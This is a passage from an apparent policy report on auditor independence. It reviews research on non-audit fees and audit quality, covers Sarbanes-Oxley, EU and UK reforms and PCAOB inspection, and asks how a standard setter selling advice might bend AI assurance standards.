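Suppose the damage from a scandal, L, is proportional to the profit from the audit, A, and the chances q and d are the same for large and small clients. Then whether silence is profitable depends on N/A, the profit from advice relative to the profit from the audit. A client with a high non-audit share will usually have a high N/A. But a scandal can also drive away unrelated clients, and that loss need not be proportional to the size of the audit, so it makes sense to test both measures, as later researchers did.

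### The link weakens

Larcker and Richardson report that the link between non-audit services and discretionary accruals disappeared when Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew controlled for company performance in a study of 3,170 companies. The three also found no significant link between non-audit services and whether companies met analysts' forecasts.

Performance matters because a model built on average companies fits unusual ones badly. A booming company will have many unpaid customer invoices, which raise its discretionary accruals. It may also need help with new computer systems or foreign taxes, which raises its non-audit fees. Both can be high even if its auditor is strict. But a company that inflates its profits also appears to perform better, so adjusting for reported performance could hide some of the manipulation researchers are looking for.

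Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, tested whether auditors are more lenient with clients that provide a larger share of their revenue. They divided each client's total fees, and separately its non-audit fees, by the auditor's total US revenue and by the estimated revenue of the local office. Among 1,871 clients of the five largest accounting firms, they found no statistically significant link between these measures and discretionary accruals. The office revenues were only estimates, which makes a real link harder to detect, but the result still counts against the view that dependence on clients routinely makes auditors lenient.

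Larcker and Richardson had data on 3,424 companies for 2000 and 2001. Like the 2002 study, they found that companies with a higher non-audit share tended to have larger accruals. To test whether this was true of companies in general, they used a method that allows the sample to contain several groups, each with its own relationship between fees and accruals, and estimates the groups from the data. An ordinary regression would fit one relationship to the whole sample.

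The positive link appeared in only about 8.5% of the sample, or roughly 430 of its 5,103 yearly observations. These companies tended to be small. Their managers and other insiders held more of the shares than at other companies, and large institutions such as pension funds held less. Larcker and Richardson interpret these traits as signs of weak governance, meaning that few people other than the auditor could restrain the managers.

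Even this result depended on measuring accruals by their absolute size, which treats a company that understates its profit by $2 million the same as one that overstates it by $2 million. Managers sometimes understate profits to save some for a later year, but an auditor who gives in to a client seems more likely to allow overstatement.

When Larcker and Richardson replaced the share with measures of the amount paid, the result reversed. Clients that paid their auditors more had smaller unexplained accruals, and the pattern was strongest among weakly governed companies. Richardson's explanation was that an auditor does not want a big client to fail, because the failure would damage the auditor's reputation. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners*, Larcker accepted that a few of the many thousands of audits will be bad, but doubted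 that the problem was general, because auditors' careers and wealth are at stake.

Larcker also thought Sarbanes-Oxley was too blunt because it punished many firms for the conduct of a few. The 8.5% figure doesn't quite support that conclusion. In a market with thousands of listed companies, 8.5% is hundreds of companies, and a rule might be worth having for their sake if it burdens the other companies only slightly. On the other hand, Enron was very large, unlike the small companies where the link appeared.

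Larcker and Richardson had a conflict of interest because Ernst & Young, one of the accounting firms whose audits they studied, helped pay for their research.

### Warnings and corrections

Going-concern warnings are a better test than accruals of whether auditors stand up to clients. The auditor decides whether to issue a warning, whereas managers choose a company's accruals and the auditor only approves them.

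*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern warnings at 944 companies in financial distress in 2000. Auditors who earned high non-audit fees from a distressed client were no less likely to issue a warning. The researchers also found no link between warnings and either audit fees or total fees. The results held when they allowed for fees and warnings influencing each other.

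*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies*, a study of manufacturers under financial stress, also found no link between warnings and non-audit fees, whether measured in dollars or relative to audit fees. Auditors that charged higher audit fees were more likely to give a warning. This is probably because companies in trouble take more work to audit, but it could also be because well-paid auditors find more problems.

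These results favor the auditors, but the test may miss the years when advisory income was most tempting. A company short of cash may stop hiring consultants well before it fails, so its auditor would already have lost most of that income by the time the auditor had to decide whether to issue a warning.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied companies that corrected their accounts between 1995 and 2000. They had private fee data from before the SEC's disclosure rule, broken down by type of service. This breakdown is a great advantage because tax advice and accounting system design pose very different risks that auditors will end up reviewing their own work.

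Larcker and Richardson describe a 2003 version of a study that used a matched sample of 174 companies and found no consistent link between higher non-audit fees and more restatements. The only link was between tax services and fewer restatements. A knowledge spillover could explain this, because someone who prepares a company's tax return goes through many of the figures that the auditor examines and may notice a mistake. Another possible explanation is that well-organised companies are more likely to hire their auditor for tax work.

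The lack of a link for other services is weaker evidence, because a study of so few companies would probably miss a modest effect, particularly when it divides the fees by type.

### Companies choose how much advice to buy

In Gujarat, the researchers randomly chose which plants would get the new kind of audit. Companies decide for themselves how much advice to buy from their auditors, so those that buy a lot differ from the others before the audit begins. Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan found in 2003 that non-audit fees are higher at companies that are larger, grow faster, operate abroad or issue new shares and debt.

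Some of these differences make advice look worse than it is. Fast growth raises both a company's need for advice and the accruals that a model cannot explain. If careful companies avoid buying advice from their auditors for appearances' sake, the heavy buyers will include more of the careless ones, whose accounts would have been worse anyway. Kinney and colleagues note that some companies voluntarily restricted the services they bought from their auditors, even ones the law allowed.

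Other differences make advice look better. Large companies tend to have more accountants and stronger controls, which may prevent errors that a compromised auditor would have let through. A company with a strong board may also feel safe buying advice from its auditor because the board will oversee both the company and the auditor. In that case the heavy buyers have better accounts to begin with, and comparing them with other companies hides any harm from the advice.

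The bias can therefore go either way, and statistical controls remove only the part that researchers can measure. In a 2002 study, Antle and colleagues tried to address this by estimating audit fees, non-audit fees and accruals together, allowing each to influence the others. Across 2,443 yearly observations of British companies from 1992 to 2000, higher non-audit fees were associated with smaller unexplained accruals. The result was similar for 1,430 American companies in 2000. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported the opposite, but methods like Antle's depend heavily on assumptions about which factors affect fees without affecting accruals.

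### The studies combined

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined the results of multiple studies and found a correlation of only 0.02 between high non-audit fees and lower-quality accounts. If half of all companies paid high non-audit fees and half had worse than average accounts, that correlation would mean that 51% of the high-fee companies had worse than average accounts, compared with 49% of the others.

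The meta-analysis also found harm on particular measures. Companies with higher fees had more signs of managed earnings and fewer going-concern warnings. But the studies measured quality in such different ways that a single average of their results means little. Combining them does not remove the problem of selection either, because if most of the studies share the same bias, the average will too.

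*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 studies from many countries, published between 1985 and 2022. It finds no clear evidence that non-audit services reduce the actual quality of audits. Tax advice looks less problematic than other consulting.

Their list of 14 studies on qualified audit opinions, in which an auditor objects to something in the accounts, is a little less comforting. Six studies found that auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer such opinions, six found no significant effect, one found that they gave slightly more, and one, from Spain, had mixed results. If advice made no difference, one would expect about as many significant results showing more qualified opinions as showing fewer. Quick and colleagues suggest a possible innocent explanation, that advice may solve a client's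 problems before the audit and leave the auditor with less to object to.

A low number of going-concern warnings is similarly ambiguous. More recently, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange studied the frequency and accuracy of auditors' warnings about distressed companies in Australia. Auditors with higher non-audit fees were significantly less likely to give a warning. Taken alone, that could mean that they were protecting their income, or that they knew their clients better and gave fewer false alarms.

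The politics of the subject may have influenced which results were published. Leading accounting journals seldom publish replications or studies that find no effect, yet several such papers followed the 2002 study. Jere Francis, an accounting professor, wrote in 2004 that the study had upset the accounting establishment and that some academics were sympathetic to publishing papers that refuted it. The refutations may still be right, since they use different samples and methods and most of them reach the same conclusion.

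Together, the studies make it unlikely that selling advice did much damage to the average audit before 2002. They are much less informative about rare disasters. Suppose serious audit failures occur in 1% of audits and heavy sales of advice double the rate to 2%. A study of 944 companies, half of them heavy buyers, would be expected to find about nine failures among the heavy buyers and five among the rest, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Doubling the number of audit failures like Enron's would matter a great deal to investors, but most of these studies could not have detected it.

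### Investors and lawyers

The evidence against selling advice is stronger for independence in appearance, which depends on what outsiders believe. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies with unexpectedly high non-audit fees had slightly lower stock returns on the day they disclosed those fees. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew objected that companies often disclosed other bad news in the same filing, and found no market reaction to the fees after accounting for that news.

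Francis and Ke (2006), one of the few studies of appearance that Ghosh lists, avoided the problem by measuring how strongly share prices responded when companies later announced their quarterly profits. If investors trust the figures, an unexpectedly good profit should raise the price more than if they suspect the auditor of being lenient. The sample contained 16,910 announcements by 3,133 companies, from the year before each company disclosed its fees and the year after. The study counted non-audit fees as high if they exceeded $1,074,000 and made up more than 57% of everything the company paid its auditor.

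Before the disclosures, investors did not discount the profits of companies that later turned out to pay high fees. Afterwards they did, and the share price of a typical high-fee company responded 26% less to unexpected profits. At a share price of $100, a profit ten cents a share above the forecast would have raised the price by about 59 cents without the disclosure, but only about 44 cents with it. Among high-fee companies with large accruals, where an auditor's judgement matters most, the response was 43% weaker. Companies with small accruals showed no effect.

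The result also held when Francis and Ke left out announcements made after Enron restated its earnings in October 2001, so panic about Enron does not fully explain it. Investors reacted to large fees, but a high non-audit share, the measure that dominated the early research, made no significant difference on its own. Francis and Ke warn that investors might also have read high fees as a sign of something else, such as a company restructuring.

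Lawyers appear to draw similar conclusions. Schmidt (2012), in *Perceived Auditor Independence and Audit Litigation*, found that restatements disclosed between 2001 and 2007 were more likely to lead to a lawsuit against the auditor when non-audit fees were higher or made up a larger share of the auditor's total fees. All the companies had corrected their accounts, so the study compares known errors. Schmidt's interpretation is that people who sue expect jurors to see a well-paid adviser as a compromised auditor. The errors may also have been worse where the fees were higher, in which case the lawsuits reflect more than appearance.

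*Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?* reviews 40 years of research and finds no "smoking gun" connecting non-audit services with audit failures, but accepts that these services can damage the appearance of independence. It suggests that this may be more than a problem of perception, because share prices are significantly lower at companies that pay their auditors large non-audit fees, which means such a company bears a cost even if its auditor is honest.

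*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* offers two possible explanations for why investors worry about a problem that researchers have had such difficulty finding. Investors may have overreacted to a danger that does not exist, or exists only in a small group of companies. If so, a company could keep its adviser as auditor and try to reassure investors. Alternatively, accruals and going-concern warnings may be such crude measures of audit quality that the studies missed a real decline. In that case, investors may have noticed a risk that the researchers could not.

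## What happened after regulators restricted advice to audit clients

Most of the research on American audit fees covers years when accounting firms could still sell a wide range of advice to the companies they audited. Since then, the United States has banned most of those sales, the European Union has banned many and capped the rest, and the UK's four largest firms have agreed to run their audit practices as separate businesses. The effects of these rules are hard to isolate because each arrived alongside other reforms. The most direct evidence concerns the inspectors introduced alongside the American ban.

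### The American ban

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. Section 201, as set out in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), makes it illegal for an accounting firm to provide any of these services to a public company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping and other work on the company's accounting records
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations, and opinions on whether the price in a deal is fair
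- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management functions and human resources
- broking, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services that have nothing to do with the audit

Much of the list is about self-review. The internal auditing that Andersen did for Enron, for example, would now be illegal.

An auditor may sell a client tax advice, or any other service the Act doesn't ban, if the client's audit committee approves it in advance. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and its auditor. The company must also tell investors what the committee approved.

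Section 206 deals with auditors who go to work for a client. A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive, finance chief or another senior financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm during the year before the new audit begins. An audit manager who hopes to become the client's finance chief has a reason to please the client, and former colleagues may later trust the manager's figures too readily. The restriction covers only these senior posts, so the manager could take a lesser job at the client immediately.

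The Act's ban covers only a firm's own audit clients, so accounting firms can still advise other companies. Deloitte can sell consulting to a bank that KPMG audits, and vice versa. Each firm lost some customers but could replace them with its competitors' audit clients.

Section 301 of the Act also made the audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor, and barred committee members from taking consulting fees from the company. This is a small step towards the third position on AI assurance. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the managers who prepared the accounts should no longer be the ones who choose.

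Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit body supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB sets auditing standards for public companies, a job the profession used to do itself, and it inspects and disciplines accounting firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work.

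Public companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee based on their market value. If the total fee were $300 million, a company that made up 0.2% of the market's value would owe $600,000. It could not reduce that amount by complaining about an inspection or changing its auditor. The United States already has a levy much like the one reformers propose for AI, except that it pays for inspectors and companies still hire their own auditors.

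### The European cap

EU Regulation 537/2014 bans a longer list of services for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, and limits what they can earn from the rest. It bans most tax work and services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial controls, although member states may allow some tax and valuation work that has little or no effect on the accounts. The ban also covers the other firms in the auditor's international network.

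The cap applies once an auditor has sold permitted services to a client for three years in a row. From then on, the auditor's yearly fees for those services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. For example, a company that paid €9 million, €10 million and €11 million for its last three audits, an average of €10 million, can buy up to €7 million of permitted services from its auditor in the fourth year. Services that the law requires do not count towards the limit.

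The earlier inequality, q(A + N) > dL, gives some idea of the cap's effect. If a dollar of advice is as profitable as a dollar of auditing, the cap keeps N, the profit from advice, below 0.7A. For the auditor with $2 million of future audit profit, N could be at most $1.4 million. The expected cost of reporting a problem would then be 0.5 × $3.4 million = $1.7 million, less than the $2 million expected cost of silence, so the auditor would be better off reporting it. But if a dollar of advice were twice as profitable as a dollar of auditing, N could reach $2.8 million, and the expected cost of reporting would rise to $2.4 million, more than the cost of silence.

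The 70% cap on non-audit fees is based mainly on reasoning about incentives. Studies of American companies found little connection between the non-audit share of fees and the quality of accounts, and nothing in the research singles out 70% as the right figure.

Under a separate rule on economic dependence, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one client for three consecutive years must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The committee then considers whether a second auditor should review the work. If the dependence continues, the committee must decide whether to keep the firm, which it can do for no more than two more years.

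Both rules remained in force in June 2026, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

### Separate businesses inside British firms

The collapse of Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, in 2018 led to several official reviews of auditing. In 2019, the Competition and Markets Authority recommended that the Big Four separate their audit practices from the rest of their business, so that the larger profits from other services would not affect auditors' incentives. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, published principles for the separation in 2020, and all four firms met its 2024 deadline. The separation was nominally voluntary, but the firms had little choice. FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024) describes an initiative that "required" the firms "to voluntarily split" their practices.

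This is operational separation. The firm keeps one brand and one set of owners, but FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024) calls for these divisions inside it:

| Area | What the principles require |
|---|---|
| Control | An audit board with an independent chair and an independent majority, which oversees the audit practice |
| Accounts | A separate profit and loss account, and market prices for work done by specialists elsewhere in the firm |
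| Profits | Audit partners should not persistently receive more than their practice earns |
| Pay | Partners earn more for good audits, and nothing for sales passed to the rest of the firm |
| Scope | At least 75% of the practice's revenue comes from audit work |

If an auditor noticed that a client's computer systems were out of date, a partner might have earned credit under the old arrangements for introducing the client to the firm's consultants. Now the introduction brings the partner no bonus and the audit practice no fee. If the audit needs a tax specialist, the practice can still borrow one from the other side of the firm and pay for the time.

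In July 2026, the FRC judged all four firms materially compliant and credited the separation with improving audit quality (*Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*). It fully assessed only two of them. The other two confirmed their own compliance, as part of a trial in which each firm has a full review every second year.

The claim about quality is hard to check. *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by the British audit policy group CPIA, also concludes that separation has helped, but notes that stricter supervision, a new quality management standard and heavy investment came in the same period. Its evidence is mostly conversations with the accounting firms and the independent members of their audit boards, who have an interest in the arrangement appearing to work. Some of those members warned against overstating their influence.

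Independence problems also persist. In 2025–26, FRC inspectors found faults in 36% of the audits where they examined ethics and independence, down from 53% a year earlier. These percentages reflect only five and eight findings, so the drop could easily be chance.

Operational separation remains voluntary. The government had planned to give a new regulator the power to impose it, and a reserve power to break up the Big Four completely if it disappointed, but abandoned the legislation in January 2026. McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise costs for business, audits had improved enough to make reform less urgent, and parliamentary time was short.

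### EY's plan to split

EY, one of the Big Four, nearly adopted ownership separation voluntarily. In 2022, it planned to split into an audit partnership and a publicly listed consulting company. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Test Audit Safeguards as Consultancy Booms* linked the plan partly to pressure from regulators, after EY had agreed to a record $100 million settlement with the SEC over ethics violations. The split also made commercial sense, because a consulting company with no audits of its own could sell advice to every company that EY's auditors had to turn away.

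EY gave up its plan to split in April 2023, after the leaders of its American firm declined to go ahead. A major dispute was over who would get the tax specialists, whom auditors need to check tax figures but who also bring in a lot of business as advisers. The dispute suggests that the people who run audits think audits would be worse without this expertise close at hand, which supports one part of the case for combining the roles. It may equally show that neither side wanted to give up a profitable business. Since the split never happened, researchers could not compare EY's audits before and after it.

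### The prospect of selling advice later

The American ban could improve audits only if selling advice had been making them worse. Studies of the early fee disclosures mostly compared an auditor's leniency with the advice it was selling at the time. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) argued in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* that current sales are the wrong measure, because an auditor may be most eager to please a client that buys little advice now but could buy much more next year.

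If a company buys $100,000 of advice from its auditor in 2000 and $1 million in 2001, a study of current fees would count it as a small buyer in 2000, when the auditor had the most to gain from the company's goodwill. Causholli and colleagues found more signs of managed earnings in companies like this before Sarbanes-Oxley. These companies had larger discretionary accruals, adjusted for performance, and were more likely to move ordinary expenses into categories that made their main business look more profitable. The effect was particularly strong where companies had powerful incentives to manage their earnings.

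This is some of the better evidence for banning sales to audit clients, because it explains how advice could do harm that the earlier studies missed. But as in those studies, fast growth could explain part of the link. Causholli and colleagues also suggest that partners' pay added to the pressure to sell, which gives some support to the British rule against rewarding auditors for sales.

### Consulting grows back

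Most of the largest accounting firms sold or spun off their consulting businesses in the early 2000s, then rebuilt them. By 2023, consulting brought in an average of 49% of the Big Four's revenue, compared with 27% from auditing and 24% from tax, according to Accounting Today's *Governance and leadership dynamics in accounting firms needs scrutiny*. *Does Big 4 Consulting Impair Audit Quality?*, a 2014 working paper by Ling Lei Lisic and three colleagues, reports that consulting growth in the decade after the ban came mainly from companies that the firms did not audit.

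That growth lets researchers test a different worry. Even if a firm sells no advice to a particular audit client, a successful consulting business might draw its best people and its leaders' attention away from auditing. In the version of their study published in 2019, Lisic and her co-authors found that greater reliance on consulting went with worse audits before Sarbanes-Oxley, but they did not find the same link afterwards. Banning firms from advising the clients they audit may have removed most of the danger, or audits may have improved because of inspections, which began at almost the same time.

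Donelson, Ege and colleagues (2020), in *The revival of large consulting practices at the Big 4 and audit quality*, studied audit quality after the Big Four bought consulting firms. They used restatements to measure quality and compared changes over time between affected and unaffected audits, according to the abstract in University of Notre Dame's *Imdieke paper accepted by Accounting, Organizations and Society*. They separated purchases of firms specialising in enterprise resource planning, the software that many large companies use to run their finances, from other purchases. They also interviewed 17 experienced auditors.

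Donelson and colleagues concluded that the effect of buying consultants depended on how closely the new services were related to auditing. The interviews suggested that consultants whose work was close to auditing gave auditors useful expertise. Someone who installs financial software, for example, knows where its figures can go wrong. Buying consultants in unrelated fields seemed to make audits worse, because it made the firm's culture more commercial. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common either effect is, and auditors may not be the best judges of their own firm's culture.

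Stronger evidence of distraction comes from local audit offices. *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* (Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer, 2021) found that audits were worse in offices that put more emphasis on selling other services, even for clients that bought little or no advice themselves. The usual explanations are that auditors want to protect their advisory fees or are reviewing their own advice, but these clients gave them little or nothing of either kind to protect or review. Partners who spend their time winning tax and consulting work may have less time for audits.

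The researchers could measure how much an office sold to its audit clients as a group, but not its sales to everyone else, because American companies disclose only what they pay their own auditor, not other accounting firms. The harm they found could be smaller or larger in offices that mainly advise companies they don't audit. It is also possible that badly run offices both chase sales and do poor audits, without one causing the other. Still, if selling advice does distract auditors, a ban on selling it to audit clients cannot remove the distraction. Restricting what the audit practice does, as the British 75% rule tries to, is a more direct response.

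The ban may also have tempted accounting firms to give up audit clients so they could sell them consulting instead. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* (Cowle, Kleppe and colleagues, 2022) examined whether companies changed auditors more often when they might be worth more to an accounting firm as consulting customers than as audit clients. To identify these companies, the researchers compared the needs that companies mentioned in calls with investors against the services that accounting firms offered. Colorado State University's *Research sees shift in strategy among Big Four accounting consulting firms* explains that auditing brings lower margins and higher risks, so it often makes business sense for both sides to end the audit relationship and work together on consulting.

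An auditor that hopes to switch to advising a client in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with that client now. A same-client ban therefore reduces N, the future profit from advice, but not quite to zero. A compulsory wait between auditing a company and advising it would reduce N further. Section 206 imposes a wait on certain people who move to a client, but not on the firm.

### Why the effect of the ban is hard to isolate

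Each term in the inequality changed at about the same time. The ban reduced N. Giving audit committees control over hiring should have reduced q, the chance that an unfavorable report loses the client. Inspections increased d, the chance that a concealed problem is exposed, and Andersen's collapse showed every other firm how large L, the loss from exposure, could be.

The auditor in the earlier example, with $6 million of future advice at stake, did better by staying silent. There are at least two ways to change its decision.

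| Change | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × $8m = $4m | 0.1 × $20m = $2m | Silence |
| A ban removes the $6m of advice | 0.5 × $2m = $1m | $2m | Reporting |
| Inspections raise the chance of exposure to 25% | $4m | 0.25 × $20m = $5m | Reporting |

If the auditor reports the problem after both reforms, an outsider cannot tell which reform led to the report, or whether either would have been enough alone.

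Sarbanes-Oxley also required lead audit partners to hand a client over to a colleague after five years, and it imposed new rules on company managers. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their companies' accounts personally and could lose bonuses if misconduct led to a restatement. The Act also made it illegal for them to mislead or coerce an auditor. Better accounts after 2002 could therefore have come from more careful managers, even if auditors behaved no differently.

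The restrictions also began in stages. SEC rules that took effect in February 2001 had already restricted some services and made companies disclose their auditors' fees, with transitional arrangements for valuation and internal auditing until August 2002. Some companies stopped buying advice from their auditors before they had to. The final years before the Act therefore poorly represent an unrestricted market.

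The ban covered public companies across the whole country at once, so researchers can't easily compare them with similar companies outside it. Companies that had never bought the banned services are an imperfect comparison group because they differed from the heavy buyers in size, growth and complexity.

The evidence for the ban is therefore indirect. It consists of the findings on future fees before 2002, the contrast that Lisic and her co-authors found between the two periods, and the reasoning about self-review and lost income. The case for the one-year wait, the EU's fee cap and the internal divisions in British firms depends more on reasoning. The case for inspection is stronger because researchers could compare auditors who faced the same rules on advice but not the same inspectors.

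### What inspection changed

DeFond and Lennox, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), found that more than 600 accounting firms with fewer than 100 public-company clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. These firms tended to have worse results in reviews of their work, and a poorer record of following the PCAOB's rules, than the firms that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern warning from the new auditor.

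The threat of inspection appears to have driven out firms that expected to do badly. New rules also made auditing public companies more expensive, which would have hurt small firms regardless of quality. But cost alone does not easily explain why the small firms that left did worse work than those that stayed. Auditors may also be more cautious than usual with struggling new clients, which could account for some of the extra warnings.

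*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) came closer to an experiment. Auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States have to follow American rules, including the ban on advice. The PCAOB could inspect auditors in some countries, but governments in others, such as China, kept its inspectors out. Both groups of auditors faced the same restrictions on what they could sell, but those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to be caught if they broke the rules.

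The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managed earnings. The two groups did not differ in this way before the inspections began, so the gap was not just a long-standing difference between countries. Other reforms in the countries that admitted inspectors could still explain part of it. Even so, this comparison isolates the effect of inspection much better than any study of Sarbanes-Oxley has isolated the effect of the ban.

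The benefit depends on having an inspector that auditors take seriously, and the PCAOB has changed a great deal since 2025. The SEC chairman pushed out the PCAOB's previous chair in July 2025, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at EY before retiring in 2019 (PCAOB, 2026). He knows how audits work from the inside, but his career is also an example of the familiarity threat in the accountants' own ethics code.

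The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362 million, 9% less than in 2025. Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*, a law firm's summary, lists cuts of $6 million to inspections and $4 million to enforcement. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that the PCAOB was preparing in August to close the office that represented investors' interests.

Enforcement has continued, though. In November 2026, the PCAOB revoked the registrations of 97 accounting firms, its largest mass revocation ever, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). Five days after that report, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) described new teams for strategic risk, "super intelligence", global networks, unaffiliated firms and international cases.

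*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that PCAOB staff found audit quality continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms, and that the six largest firms' results also improved. However, inspectors also find fewer faults when inspections get easier, so these results alone cannot show that auditors are doing better work.

Logothetis wants inspectors to use accounting firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts to examine more closely. He told an advisory group that this might allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). It could be a sensible use of a smaller budget, since a firm usually knows which of its audits were difficult. But a firm that wants to hide a bad audit could rate it as low-risk, so the PCAOB would still need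 to pick some audits at random.

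## Does selling services bend the standard

Research on auditors mostly examines whether they enforced the accounting rules, and seldom whether the people who wrote the rules had something to sell. An AI standard setter could apply its criteria honestly to every client and still mislead the public if it wrote those criteria to suit its audit and advisory business.

A bent standard distorts the assessment of every company that follows it, even those with scrupulous auditors, while a lenient audit affects only one company. A bent standard is also harder to detect. In Gujarat, re-checks showed that auditors had misreported pollution, but they could not have shown that the legal limit was too high.

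### Three ways to bend a standard

A standard setter that sells certificates may write a lenient standard so that more clients pass. For example, it could require companies to test whether their AI agents leak customers' data but set no maximum failure rate. Almost any company could then pass simply by running the tests.

A standard setter that sells advice may prefer a complex or vague standard. If the standard requires "appropriate" monitoring without defining the term, a company has good reason to pay the setter for advice on what it means.

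A standard setter that sells software, testing or insurance may tailor the standard to its own products. It could require activity logs in the format its own monitoring tool produces. A competitor's tool might catch just as many failures, but companies using it would not meet the standard.

Each of these choices can also have an honest motive. An easy first edition may persuade companies to take part, a vague requirement leaves room for new technology, and a setter may specify its own tool because it knows the tool works. A standard's text alone therefore rarely shows whether sales influenced it.

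Leniency and complexity can also conflict. Suppose 100 companies consider applying for a certificate that costs $50,000, and the setter charges $100,000 to help a company prepare.

| Type of standard | Pass without help | Pass after buying help | Give up | Certificate income | Advisory income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 5 | 5 | $4.75 million | $0.5 million |
| Demanding but clear | 40 | 30 | 30 | $3.5 million | $3 million |
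| Complex | 10 | 70 | 20 | $4 million | $7 million |

In this invented example, a setter that sold only certificates would earn the most from the lenient standard. If it also sold advice, it would earn $11 million from the complex standard, more than twice as much as from the lenient one. A low pass rate doesn't prove that a standard makes anyone safer, since companies may be failing on paperwork. The example also suggests that a ban on selling advice could push a setter that still sells certificates towards leniency.

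### Biased ground rules

In American procurement law, part of this problem is known as "biased ground rules". The agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO) described this conflict of interest in a 1995 decision on a protest by Aetna Government Health Plans. It arises when a company helps to write the specifications for a government contract and could then compete for the work. The company might skew the competition in its own favour, deliberately or not.

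Under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing type of product generally may not supply that product for a reasonable period, which must last at least as long as the first production contract. This restriction applies without proof that the specifications were biased.

The regulation makes exceptions for expertise. A company that develops a new system may go on to build it, because its head start is hard to avoid. Industry representatives may help draft specifications if government officials supervise and control the work.

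Applied to AI, the general rule would stop whoever writes a standard from selling tests, advice or insurance under it. But AI standards differ from an agency's equipment purchases, where officials approve the specifications and the contracts eventually end. A private AI standard may have no outside supervisor, and whoever wrote it can revise it every few months.

### Credit raters that also sold advice

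The closest statistical evidence comes from India, where credit rating agencies sell other services, such as advice on managing risk, to some of the companies they rate. In 2010, the Indian securities regulator made the agencies disclose these sales. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses the disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015. Only 473 of them bought other services from a rater at any point.

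Buyers of these services tended to be larger and more profitable than other companies, so one would expect them to have better ratings anyway. Baghai and Becker therefore compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Suppose agencies X and Y both rate a steel company, and only X also advises it. The company's good financial health should raise both agencies' ratings, not just X's. The comparison also accounted for the possibility that X was more generous than Y to all companies that year.

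Agencies rated their advisory clients about 0.3 notches higher than other agencies rated the same companies. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+. Companies that paid more for other services also got higher ratings.

The gap grew to about one notch for companies whose raters disagreed and that had at least one rating just below a threshold that matters to regulators and investors. These companies had the most to gain from a generous rating. Baghai and Becker advise caution about this result because they chose the companies partly based on ratings.

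Later defaults suggest that the higher ratings were inaccurate, rather than the result of the agency learning more about the companies it advised or making them safer. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, a substantial difference given the average default rate of 3.8%. If advising companies had given the agency better information, the effect would have been the opposite.

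The higher ratings could have other explanations. A company might buy advice from whichever agency already rates it generously, although payments made a year earlier also predicted higher ratings, which counts somewhat against this. The advice might also have taught companies how to look good in the agency's model. Baghai and Becker could not distinguish this from an agency favouring its clients. For someone relying on an AI certificate, coaching would be about as harmful as favouritism, because it can produce a misleading pass even if the tester is honest.

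The Indian agencies sold their other services through separate subsidiaries, behind firewalls, which are rules meant to stop two parts of an organisation from sharing information or influencing each other's work. Advisory clients still received higher ratings, which suggests that operational separation may not prevent bias. The study did not compare agencies with and without firewalls, so it cannot show how much worse the ratings would have been without them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Non-rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), a summary of the research, suggests that companies could disclose payments to raters as they already do for accountants.

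The study is about ratings, and its method could not have detected an agency bending its standard. If an agency had loosened its criteria for every company to attract business, its ratings would have risen for advisory clients and other companies alike, and the statistical adjustment for each agency's overall generosity would have removed the effect.

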